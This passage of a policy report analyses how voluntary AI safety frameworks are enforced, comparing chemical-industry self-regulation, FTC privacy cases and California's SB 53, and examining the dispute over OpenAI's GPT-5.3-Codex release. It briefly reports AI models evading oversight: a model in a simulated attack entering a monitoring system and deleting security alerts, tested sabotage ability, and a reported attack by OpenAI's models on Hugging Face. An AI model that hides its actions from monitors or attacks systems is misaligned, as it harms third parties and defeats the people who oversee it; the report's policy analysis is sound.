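A safety framework mainly addresses harm to outsiders. Most victims of an engineered pathogen or an attack on a power grid would never have dealt with the developer whose model made it possible. If customers and investors treat a broken safety promise as they treat pollution, R is close to zero, and the condition for a promise to hold becomes G ≤ psF. With F at SB 53's maximum of $1 million, a developer that considered only money would break any promise that cost more than that to keep, even if it were certain to be caught and fined.

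The comparison is imperfect, partly because a broken promise can wrong a customer even when the danger falls on someone else. A bank that chose a developer's model because of its published safeguards has been misled if those safeguards don't exist, and the British study counted misleading advertisements as wrongs against customers. The bank may also wonder what else the developer has overstated. This argument is strongest for precise statements that the customer relied on, and much weaker for a promise of "appropriate" measures that the customer never read.

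Share prices also reflect employees' reactions only to the extent that investors foresee them. A researcher may resign over a risk to strangers even if her own pay and conditions are excellent. If enough scarce specialists care about such risks, endangering outsiders could hurt an AI developer in a way that it would not hurt an oil refinery.

Other differences make informal pressure look weaker. Many safety commitments in a framework apply before anyone has been hurt, so there may be no victim for a newspaper to interview. The share-price studies examine misconduct that a company had admitted or an authority had alleged or established, so they measure how audiences react to a definite accusation, which a hedged commitment may never produce.

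### Responsible Care: a shared promise without sanctions

The chemical industry offers a test of what companies do when nobody enforces their promises to protect outsiders. In December 1984, gas escaped from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The industry's American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, launched Responsible Care in 1989 in response to public distrust. Members had to accept codes on matters such as pollution prevention, plant safety and emergency planning, and each company assessed its own progress. Jennifer Nash, who reviewed several such programmes, argues that trade associations impose such codes only when the public and the government already regard the industry as dangerous or untrustworthy.

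The public tended to blame the whole industry for an accident, so every company had an interest in the others' good behaviour. But each could benefit from the programme's reputation without spending much on safety. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, describes three forms of this problem. A company can stay outside the programme and benefit anyway (*free riding*), join because it has a bad record to hide (*adverse selection*), or join and then relax its efforts (*moral hazard*).

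In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether members improved their environmental performance faster than similar non-members. They used data from 1987 to 1996 from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal record of the chemicals that industrial plants release. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's releases with those expected for a plant of its size and industry.

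King and Lenox found no evidence that joining sped up improvement, and members improved more slowly than non-members. They concluded that industry self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, since opportunism can overcome even strong pressure to conform. Chemical companies did become cleaner over the period, which Lenox attributed mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Informal pressure may therefore have helped make the industry cleaner as a whole without making members keep the specific promise they had signed.

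Two later studies by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, published in 2013, covered the years 1988 to 2001 and corrected for the fact that companies choose whether to join Responsible Care. They estimated that the program raised members' toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent compared with similar plants, but cut the likelihood of industrial accidents by more than two-thirds. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant and makes the news the same day, so companies have selfish reasons to prevent one. If that explains the difference, voluntary AI commitments should work best against failures that would immediately embarrass or damage the developer.

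Terry Yosie, a representative of the trade association, defended the programme in 2002, telling the Duke Chronicle that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that members now had to follow a security programme with "third-party verification". The association later also required outside auditors to certify members' management systems. King considers such checks a common feature of successful programmes. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, published by the Tuck School of Business, he writes that, according to a federal government report, his research with Lenox directly helped Responsible Care achieve its promise.

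King's account suggests that outside criticism can change how an industry polices itself, though he is describing the influence of his own work and gives no figures for pollution after certification began. Certifying a management system also confirms only that a company has procedures and follows them, so a plant can pass the audit and still pollute heavily. The outside review of Anthropic's policy is limited in the same way, because it too checks procedures.

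### Privacy policies: self-written promises with a regulator behind them

Online privacy is a closer parallel to an adherence duty. In the 1990s, the United States had no general law on what companies could do with data from their websites. Companies began to post privacy policies, partly to persuade lawmakers that a law was unnecessary. The Federal Trade Commission already had the power to stop "unfair or deceptive" business practices, and it began to treat a broken privacy policy as deception. In 1998, it accused the web-hosting company GeoCities of breaking its own promise to protect personal information by passing it on, and the company settled. A state has since brought a deception claim against OpenAI.

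Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog reviewed the Commission's record in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014). They counted about 170 privacy complaints since the late 1990s. The Commission had settled or dropped nearly all of them, so courts had ruled on very few. Privacy lawyers therefore studied each settlement as they would a precedent, to work out what the Commission would tolerate. Many settlements lasted twenty years and required regular assessments by an outside expert. The Commission usually couldn't fine a company for a first deception, but it could fine one that broke a settlement. Google paid $22.5 million on that basis in 2012.

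The Commission also spelled out what vague promises required. Eli Lilly, the drug company in the Emisphere dispute, sent email reminders to people taking the antidepressant Prozac. In June 2001, an employee sent a message that revealed all 669 subscribers' email addresses to one another. Lilly's privacy statements had offered only general assurances about confidentiality and security. The Commission argued that these assurances implied reasonable precautions, and that Lilly had failed to train and supervise the employee or test the program that sent the message. Lilly settled in 2002. Solove and Hartzog argue that in cases like this one, the Commission moved from enforcing companies' exact words towards enforcing what consumers could reasonably expect.

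A regulator could read "appropriate safety mitigations" in the same way, by asking what competent developers normally do. That would be harder in AI safety, where normal practice is only a few years old and the most experienced developers are the ones under scrutiny. Courts may also reject vague orders. In 2018, a federal appeals court threw out an order requiring LabMD, a medical testing company, to adopt a reasonable data-security programme, because the order didn't specify what the company had to do. The Commission had based that case on unfairness rather than a broken promise, but a judge could also find an order requiring "appropriate" AI safeguards too vague.

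### Why an uncertain standard made some companies more careful

Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan found that vagueness can strengthen informal enforcement. For *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011), they interviewed chief privacy officers whom experts regarded as leaders in the field. The officers couldn't predict exactly what the Federal Trade Commission would object to next, so they tried to anticipate what customers would consider a betrayal. They did not describe their work mainly as compliance with specific rules. The uncertainty also helped them win resources and influence inside their companies.

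State laws requiring companies to notify people of data breaches added to the pressure. A breach that a company might once have kept quiet could now become a news story, and privacy officers could point to a rival's publicized breach to argue for more spending. This is close to braiding, since the law forced companies to disclose breaches and left much of the punishment to customers and the press.

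In a later book, *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), Bamberger and Mulligan compared five countries and found the strongest corporate privacy management in Germany and the United States, where the rules were more ambiguous. Companies in France and Spain concentrated on meeting detailed formal requirements. The countries differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of ambiguity, and the interviewees were describing their own work.

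Even if the finding holds, it offers little reassurance about hedged AI commitments. The privacy officers had a reason to leave a margin for error because someone else would interpret the uncertain standard they faced. A developer that promises "appropriate" safeguards and also decides what is appropriate has no such reason. A vague commitment could have the effect that Bamberger and Mulligan describe only if an outside body with some power over the developer made the final decision about what it meant.

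### What vague wording did to readers

Privacy researchers have also measured vagueness itself. Joel Reidenberg, Jaspreet Bhatia, Travis Breaux and Thomas Norton, in *Ambiguity in Privacy Policies and the Impact of Regulation* (2016), sorted vague terms into four groups:

- conditions, such as "as needed" and "appropriate"
- generalizations, such as "generally"
- words of possibility, such as "may"
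- loose quantities, such as "some" and "certain"

They built a vagueness score from survey participants' comparisons of these terms and applied it to companies' policies. Policies based on US financial regulators' model form were clearer than those that companies drafted freely. A standard form might also make safety frameworks clearer, many of which rely on words from the first and third groups.

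In a related experiment, the same researchers found that people were less willing to share personal information when a policy was vaguer about how it would be used. Readers who notice vague wording may therefore discount it before anyone breaks a promise. But participants in an experiment have to read the wording, while most website visitors never open the privacy policy.

*Disagreeable Privacy Policies* (Reidenberg et al., 2015) bears directly on q, the chance that audiences agree on a breach. It compared how privacy experts, graduate students in law and public policy, and ordinary internet users interpreted the same policies. The groups often agreed about what data a company collected but disagreed much more about whether it could share the data, and the experts disagreed among themselves. If specialists can't agree on what a privacy policy permits, a journalist will struggle to show that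 a developer has broken a promise about "acceptable" risk.

### Whether privacy practice improved

Critics accept that companies built privacy departments but doubt that products changed much. Ari Waldman interviewed engineers, designers and lawyers for *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), partly to test Bamberger and Mulligan's account. He found that chief privacy officers' commitments often failed to reach the people building the products, who tended to treat privacy as only a matter of data security or as the lawyers' job. His interviews can't show how common this was across the industry. Still, they are a reason to be careful when safety teams and senior executives describe how an AI developer keeps its commitments.

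Facebook's case suggests that enforcement had not solved the problem. The company settled deception charges with the Commission in 2011 and agreed to a long-term order on its privacy practices. In 2019, the Commission fined it $5 billion for violating that order, by far the largest privacy penalty it had imposed. Facebook's shares rose on the day in July when the press reported the amount. Investors had expected a fine of about that size because the company had warned them in April, but the rise suggests that they expected little further damage. The share-price evidence on corporate misconduct suggests that customers are well placed to punish a company that harms them, and Facebook's users were customers in the broad sense. But many had no comparable service to move to, and advertisers, who provided most of the revenue, had not suffered the harm.

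Companies could also easily comply with deception law by weakening their promises. A company that wanted to sell its users' data could say so in its privacy policy, and a deception claim would then fail. A duty to follow an AI safety framework has the same gap unless the law also sets a minimum for what the framework must promise.

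## California's SB 53: legal duties to disclose around self-written promises

American privacy law largely let companies write their own promises and then held them to those promises. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) does the same for AI safety and adds several duties to disclose. A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, explain any important change to it, and report certain risks and incidents to the state. The Act sets no minimum standard of safety, so its effect on a hedged commitment depends largely on who receives this information and what they can do with it.

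### How the bill lost its audits

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and asked a group of researchers for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), based its recommendations on the principle of "trust but verify". State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, amended SB 53 to include many of the recommendations. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

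The enacted SB 53 relies more on trusting developers, and less on verifying what they do, than earlier drafts did. One draft required annual outside audits, starting in 2030, of whether developers complied with their own safety protocols, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. The enacted law has no such requirement. According to a later analysis for the California Legislature, legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped the requirement that developers publish risk assessments of models they use internally. The final version also removed the Attorney General's power to make rules, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's guide *California’s SB 53*. Instead, the state's Department of Technology recommends updates to the law's definitions each year, and the Legislature decides whether to adopt them.

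### What the public receives

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the enacted text in AGORA, defines a *frontier developer* as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Only large frontier developers must have a safety framework.

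The framework must cover *catastrophic risk*, which the Act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must have contributed by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

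A developer must describe how it "approaches" ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside evaluators, the protection of unreleased models against theft, and the risks of using a model inside the company. The Act doesn't specify what the approach should be, so a company could probably meet the requirement on outside evaluators by writing that it consults them "as appropriate".

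The developer must review its framework at least once a year. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. The Act doesn't define "material" or set a standard for the justification. On its face, the 30-day window lets a developer weaken its framework and release a model under the weaker terms before telling the public.

Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic report covers matters such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and other steps it took to follow its framework.

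These summaries can make a hedged commitment easier to judge. If a developer promises only "appropriate" tests, outsiders have nothing to check in advance. But the developer must summarize in its transparency report the assessments it carried out on a particular model, so a biosecurity expert can argue publicly that they were too weak. The report therefore raises p, the chance that outsiders discover what the developer did, and may also raise q, the chance that they agree it was a breach.

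A developer has to publish a transparency report only when it makes a model available to a third party, and giving the model to an outside evaluator doesn't count. A company could therefore use a powerful unreleased model internally for months without having to publish a report.

Developers may also redact any of these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. The Act gives readers no way to challenge a redaction, though the full version could become evidence if the Attorney General sues.

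### What only the state receives

Every three months, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The developer may choose another "reasonable schedule" if it tells the office in writing.

All frontier developers must also report a *critical safety incident* to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The definition covers:

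- theft of, tampering with or unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to defeat its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

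Most of the incidents that SB 53 requires companies to report are ones in which someone was hurt or a disaster happened. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) says that the attack by OpenAI's models on the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 fell outside the reporting rules.

Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law. Officials may share an incident report with the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency after considering the risks. The Act has no matching provision for internal-use summaries, and only staff with a specific need to know may see them. From January 2027, the office must send the Legislature and the governor an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed. That report must be anonymized and aggregated, so customers could not use it to identify and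 avoid the developer with the worst record.

### Penalties, and who may sue

The Act treats a broken promise and a misleading statement about it as separate violations. A large developer must not make a materially false or misleading statement about whether it is following its framework, and no frontier developer may mislead people about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk. Both bans exempt good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances, so an honest but unreasonable claim can still break the law.

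Suppose a framework promises a cyberattack test before every release, and the developer releases an update without one because its staff thought the rule covered only new models. If that reading was honest and reasonable, the developer didn't break the law by announcing that it had complied. A court could still find that it failed to follow its framework, because the exception for honest and reasonable mistakes covers only statements. If the framework had promised "appropriate" testing instead, the Attorney General would struggle to prove either violation.

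Penalties depend on severity and can reach $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of the smallest company that could count as a large developer. Smaller frontier developers have some of the same reporting duties, but the penalty clause mentions only large ones. Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) confirms that private parties can't sue over a developer's noncompliance, though employees can sue over retaliation.

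### How the law compares with a braided contract

SB 53 enforces information sharing but leaves much of the substance open, as a braided contract does. The comparison below is this report's own, based on the theory that Gilson, Sabel and Scott developed for contracts between companies.

| Information | Who receives it | How often | What stays hidden | Who can respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Everyone | Always public, with material changes published within 30 days | Redacted passages | Any audience, and the Attorney General in court |
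| Transparency report | Everyone | At each major release | Redacted passages, and the detail behind the summaries | Any audience, and the Attorney General in court |
| Summary of internal-use risks | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on the developer's own schedule | All of it, from the public | A small number of officials |
| Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days | The developer's identity and the details, from the public | Officials, including any to whom the office forwards the report |

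The quarterly summaries resemble the quarterly reports that Pharmacopeia and Bristol-Myers Squibb had to exchange in their drug research. Their contract let the companies decide how much effort was "reasonable", and SB 53 similarly lets the developer choose its safeguards. The ban on misleading statements also fits well with the theory of Gilson and colleagues, who want courts to protect the honesty of the exchange.

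They would probably be less happy with the duty to follow the framework, which could require a judge to decide whether safeguards were "appropriate". Baker and Choi's argument for low legal penalties and informative rulings better supports that duty. A $1 million penalty ceiling fits their argument, provided that a case produces a public ruling. The Federal Trade Commission settled or dropped nearly all its privacy cases, and if California's Attorney General does the same, the public may learn much less.

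The public also has no contract to end, whereas Bristol-Myers Squibb could study its partner's data and then stop paying for the research. Under SB 53, the people with the most information are mostly not the people with the most power to respond. The Office of Emergency Services receives reports about a developer's internal models, but the Act gives it no power to halt their use. Customers and investors, who could withdraw their money, never see those reports.

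Moreover, SB 53 requires disclosure only from the developer. The two drug companies inspected each other's work and came to depend on each other. Publishing a transparency report doesn't make a developer more dependent on its readers, so the law can increase the chance that they catch a broken promise without giving them more to withhold in response.

Finally, the developer can change the promise on its own. It only has to publish the new framework and give a reason, which nobody outside the company has to approve. In the drug companies' joint committee, by contrast, either company could block a decision.

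### Whether anyone checks what developers report

Critics object that SB 53 has no systematic verification. The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports from developers, but the Act doesn't direct it to inspect laboratories, repeat tests or compare a company's framework with its practices. The Attorney General has to suspect a violation before suing, and will usually have to rely on journalists, whistleblowers or outside groups for grounds to do so. A watchdog group made the first public allegation of a violation, over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex model. A lapse that isn't evident from public documents may never be discovered unless an employee reports it.

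*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), adds that the law doesn't require developers to have reasonable safeguards. ARI wants agencies to be able to set standards and enforce them. Without a minimum standard, a company can make a weak promise and pass an audit by keeping it.

Supporters of the law also think it needs more verification. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue that governments risk making bad rules if they act too early and leaving people unprotected if they act too late. They think SB 53 helps by producing evidence for later laws. They describe it as empowering government bodies to verify companies' claims, though the Act is much clearer about what information the state receives than about how the state would test it. They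 conclude that California must strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. One of the writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services and another Anthropic.

Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that Wiener thought in February that it was too soon to judge the law. He predicted that audits might return under California's next governor, but Newsom himself signed two laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, on September 9, 2026. "We cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework," said Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

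Neither AB 1405 nor SB 813 requires an AI developer to hire an auditor, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains. AB 1405 regulates those who offer audits of compliance with state law. From 2029, they must register with the state, and they may not review their own earlier work or take on a client if a conflict of interest could affect their judgement. Their reports must describe whether the client followed its own internal safety standards. SB 53 does little to ensure that anyone checks this. SB 813 creates a voluntary credential for *independent verification organizations*. If someone sues a developer over harm from a model, an audit under that law will be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the outcome. That gives developers some reason to pay for an audit, though a developer with something to hide may prefer not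 to have one.

In the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), dated September 18, Newsom then told officials to study stronger measures. These included placing verification organizations inside developers' laboratories, having them check safety frameworks and risk assessments, and widening the definition of a reportable incident to cover more losses of control. Inspectors in the laboratories would supply some of what SB 53 lacks as a braided arrangement, because they could see work in progress, much as the drug companies' scientists did. Employees, customers and the press would benefit only if the inspectors could publish what they found.

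The resulting recommendations, published on November 18, go further. According to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development, and be able to order an emergency shutdown. The expert advisers included Gillian Hadfield, whose interviews with California businesses showed how contracts help companies agree on what counts as a breach. State standards could similarly give audiences a common measure of what is "appropriate" in a safety framework. These proposals don't change what SB 53 requires.

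*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported in early December that the White House's Super Intelligence Force (SI Force) had set a December 31, 2026 deadline for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors.

### Why publication may help without audits

*Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) defends mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The case for it is that SB 53 makes it hard to abandon a promise quietly. Before the law, a developer could delete a commitment from its website and hope that nobody compared the versions. Now a large developer that makes such a change to the framework the law requires must publish the new text and justify the change. A developer that leaves the promise in place but ignores it breaks the law, and misleading people about its compliance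 is a further violation.

Federal law required chemical plants to report their toxic releases, which allowed King and Lenox to test whether members of Responsible Care were cleaning up faster than other companies. Without those reports, the public would have had little beyond the companies' own assessments of their progress. SB 53's transparency reports could support similar research, but AI developers would be much harder to rank than chemical plants. The plants reported quantities of named substances, whereas each AI developer chooses its own tests and thresholds.

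Publication also does little to stop a developer from keeping the word "appropriate" but applying it more loosely, since the developer probably has no modification to publish or justify. The next transparency report might reveal weaker safeguards, but only to readers who know enough to notice. Companies can also move their more precise promises into voluntary documents outside the legal framework, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done with some of theirs.

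### What Illinois, New York and the European Union would add

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028, according to Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. Illinois's audits would change the available information most, because someone other than the developer would regularly check whether it had complied. New York's legislature originally passed a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable catastrophic risk, but amendments agreed with the governor moved the act closer to California's. Developers will still have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, instead of California's usual 15 days. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, lets developers voluntarily show that they meet duties under the EU AI Act, which began to apply that August. Developers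 who sign its safety chapter give the European Commission's AI Office their frameworks and a detailed report on each covered model, but they need to publish summaries only where this helps to assess or reduce risk. The regulator may therefore learn more than it would under SB 53, while the public learns less. From August 2026, the AI Act also lets the Commission evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

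## OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex: a watchdog, the press and an ambiguous clause

On February 5, 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software and can work through long tasks on its own. Within days the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, accused OpenAI of breaking its safety framework and therefore the new law. The two sides largely agreed on what OpenAI had done but disagreed about whether one requirement in the company's Preparedness Framework applied to the model.

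### What OpenAI disclosed at launch

The Preparedness Framework ranks dangerous capabilities as High or Critical. A model has High capability in cybersecurity if it removes existing obstacles to attacking computer networks at scale, for instance by running a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity at launch, according to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the accompanying report on the model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had High capability, but it applied the rating as a precaution. The model was the first to pass the thresholds on all three of the company's cyber tests, so OpenAI couldn't rule it out. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the rating on X, as Fortune (2026) reported that day.

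Under the framework, a High rating in cybersecurity requires OpenAI to protect the model against theft, guard against misuse before releasing it to outsiders, and have safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment". A misaligned model pursues goals its developer did not intend, for example by deceiving the people who oversee it or sabotaging their research.

OpenAI described its protections against theft and misuse, which included automated monitoring of conversations and identity checks for people who often used the riskiest features. It did not claim to have met the misalignment requirement. It wrote in a note that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous and could be read as requiring misalignment safeguards for any internal use of a model with High cyber capability. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only when that capability occurs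 "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and that it would clarify this in future versions.

*Long-range autonomy* is OpenAI's term for a model's ability to complete a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without a person directing it. OpenAI said it did not yet have evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this. The Midas Project responded that OpenAI had released a High-capability model without the safeguards its framework required (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The group argued that if the wording really was unclear, OpenAI should have fixed it before the release.

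### The two readings

The requirement comes from a table in the framework. One column describes the risk that a High-capability model creates, and the next lists the safeguards. The words "in conjunction with" are in the risk column, where OpenAI explains that a model with long-range autonomy as well as cyber skills might get around controls such as monitoring or a *sandbox* (a closed environment for running a model). The safeguards column requires protection against misalignment and doesn't mention autonomy.

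| Part of the framework | For the critics' reading | For OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards column | The requirement has no autonomy condition | The column's heading calls its contents "guidelines" |
| Risk column | It explains why the safeguard exists without limiting when it applies | Without autonomy, the risk that the safeguard addresses may not arise |
| Separate entry on long-range autonomy | It already covers autonomous models with any High capability, so the cyber requirement should cover something more | It shows that OpenAI linked misalignment safeguards to autonomy |
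| Appendix on misalignment safeguards | A lack of autonomy is one way to meet the requirement | The appendix offers only illustrative examples |

OpenAI's best argument is that safeguards against a harm would add nothing if only an autonomous model could cause it and the deployed model isn't autonomous. Its framework requires safeguards to minimize the risk "associated" with a capability, and has staff start by identifying how that risk could arise in the particular deployment.

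The critics' reading fits the wording better. OpenAI included the autonomy condition in its description of the risk but not in the requirement. The entry on long-range autonomy also calls for a misalignment report when a model has High capability in any tracked category. If the cybersecurity requirement applied only to autonomous models, it would largely repeat that entry. OpenAI could reply that the entry lists only "potential" responses, while the cybersecurity requirement is firm.

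The appendix also creates a difficulty for OpenAI. It lists claims a company could use to show that it has dealt with misalignment, such as that human oversight is reliable or that a system prevents the model from taking harmful actions. One of these claims is that the model lacks autonomous capability. It would be odd to list this as a way of meeting the requirement if the requirement never applied to such a model.

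In practice, the two readings differ mainly over what OpenAI had to prove. On the critics' reading, OpenAI had to show that the model couldn't act autonomously or that other safeguards would contain it. On OpenAI's reading, the clause required misalignment safeguards only if the model had long-range autonomy, and OpenAI had to judge whether it did.

### Proxy tests for autonomy

OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust tests or threshold for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks. An OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities" on these proxies, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

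Other results in the system card make that conclusion less certain. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, or 80 percent, compared with 53 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI wrote that this performance suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". In one simulation, the model set off security alerts, found a key in a log file, used it to enter the monitoring system and deleted the alerts. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours.

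Some evidence also supported OpenAI. Irregular, a security company that tested the model, found that it solved none of the challenges in a benchmark of multi-stage attacks under realistic constraints. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found low rates of covert misbehaviour. But it also found that the model was better than earlier ones at sabotage when told to attempt it, and noted that such gains may weaken safety arguments based mainly on what a model can't do.

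This shows that OpenAI handled two uncertainties differently, though it doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy as OpenAI defined it. OpenAI assumed that the model had High cyber capability because it couldn't rule that out. But without a robust test for autonomy, it relied on weaker evidence to conclude that the model lacked it. The Midas Project challenged that conclusion, arguing that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model had already topped rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

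If the critics are right about the clause, it is hard to see how OpenAI complied with it. The company monitored its staff's use of Codex only after the fact, and acknowledged that this couldn't prevent harm in the way that an adequate safeguards report on internal deployment would require. It thought the monitoring suggested that the model had a low propensity for misalignment, which is relevant to another claim in its appendix. But the system card presents this as a "signal", not as proof that the safeguards were sufficient.

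### How the allegation reached the public

OpenAI published most of the evidence against it. Anyone could compare the framework with the system card, and the note on ambiguity pointed readers to the disputed requirement. The chance that outsiders would discover the conduct, p in the earlier formula, was therefore close to 1. SB 53 may have contributed little to this, because OpenAI had published system cards for earlier models before the law existed.

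Even so, outsiders lacked some of the information they needed. The framework doesn't define "large-scale" internal deployment, and the system card doesn't state how many employees used the model or for what. It also doesn't reproduce the Safety Advisory Group's reasoning about autonomy. An employee might know these things, but a watchdog group has to rely on what the company publishes or somebody leaks.

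Few customers would compare a 21-page framework with a long technical report. The Midas Project does this for them through Watchtower, a public tracker of changes to companies' safety policies and alleged violations of them. SB 53 made the group's criticism more newsworthy because the group could allege that OpenAI had broken the law and might have to pay a fine, not just that the company had interpreted a voluntary policy generously.

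Nolan's article in Fortune, on February 10, drew responses from OpenAI and the California Attorney General's office, neither of which had any obligation to answer the Midas Project. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". The Attorney General's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but couldn't comment on possible investigations, even to confirm or deny one. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety advocacy group Encode, had written on X that OpenAI was calling its criteria ambiguous instead of admitting that it hadn't followed its plan. He had read the documents and said "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

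Fortune revised the article the same day. It changed the headline to make clear that OpenAI disputed the allegation, moved the company's claim of compliance higher up, and clarified that OpenAI had meant its system card note to explain wording it considered ambiguous. The magazine did not withdraw the allegation, but readers who saw only the new headline would learn of a dispute between OpenAI and a critic, which is less damaging to the company than a report that it may have broken the law.

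Fortune's decision to give both sides is hard to fault, because a reporter can't settle the meaning of a disputed clause. Hedged or ambiguous wording therefore protects a developer in the press as well as in court. The article also described the safeguards as due before deployment without mentioning that the requirement concerns large-scale use inside the company, a detail that matters to the dispute.

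The February story did give reporters and critics a basis for later scrutiny. After the attack on Hugging Face in July, Fortune (2026) again asked Calvin and Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, about the framework. This time both thought the models appeared to have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity.

### Who agreed that it was a breach

Several critics thought OpenAI had broken its commitment. Gallagher, writing from the Midas Project's side in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, reports that Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler also found the clause unambiguous. These critics all wrote after the dispute began and already followed AI safety closely.

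An earlier reading is better evidence because its writer couldn't have known how the clause would matter. When OpenAI published the framework in April 2025, ailabwatch summarized the High cybersecurity requirements as including misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment, but added "probably". This matches the critics' later interpretation, though the "probably" gives limited support to OpenAI's claim that the wording was unclear.

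Agreement among AI safety specialists didn't spread to the people who could penalize OpenAI heavily. No major customer or investor publicly called the release a breach, and the Attorney General took no public position. As Gallagher points out, no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a model ships. OpenAI needed only to make the question look open to these audiences, not to persuade them that its reading was correct, and admitting that its wording was ambiguous helped.

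This admission was candid, but it also served OpenAI's interests. Saying that it had overlooked a requirement might have provided evidence for a penalty under SB 53. The law's adherence duty may therefore have made OpenAI less frank, although the company might have defended its conduct even without that duty.

Whether the promise holds also depends heavily on the size of the penalty. With the invented figures used earlier, a $50 million gain and a $400 million loss of trust, the promise holds if discovery is certain and q is at least 12.5 percent. If the loss were only $40 million, OpenAI would come out ahead by breaking the promise, even if everyone agreed that it had done so.

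### What OpenAI lost and what it changed

The visible consequence for OpenAI was some bad publicity. The Attorney General has announced no action over the February allegation. He did sue OpenAI in November 2026, but over the Hugging Face attack, under public nuisance and unfair competition law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He may have investigated the February allegation privately, so the lack of a public case doesn't mean that his office accepted OpenAI's reading.

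There is no public evidence that the dispute reduced use of GPT-5.3-Codex. Customers had little reason to react, since the disputed safeguards concerned what the model might do inside OpenAI. OpenAI also kept releasing models with the same rating as GPT-5.3-Codex. In March 2026, it introduced GPT-5.4 Thinking, its first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cyber capability.

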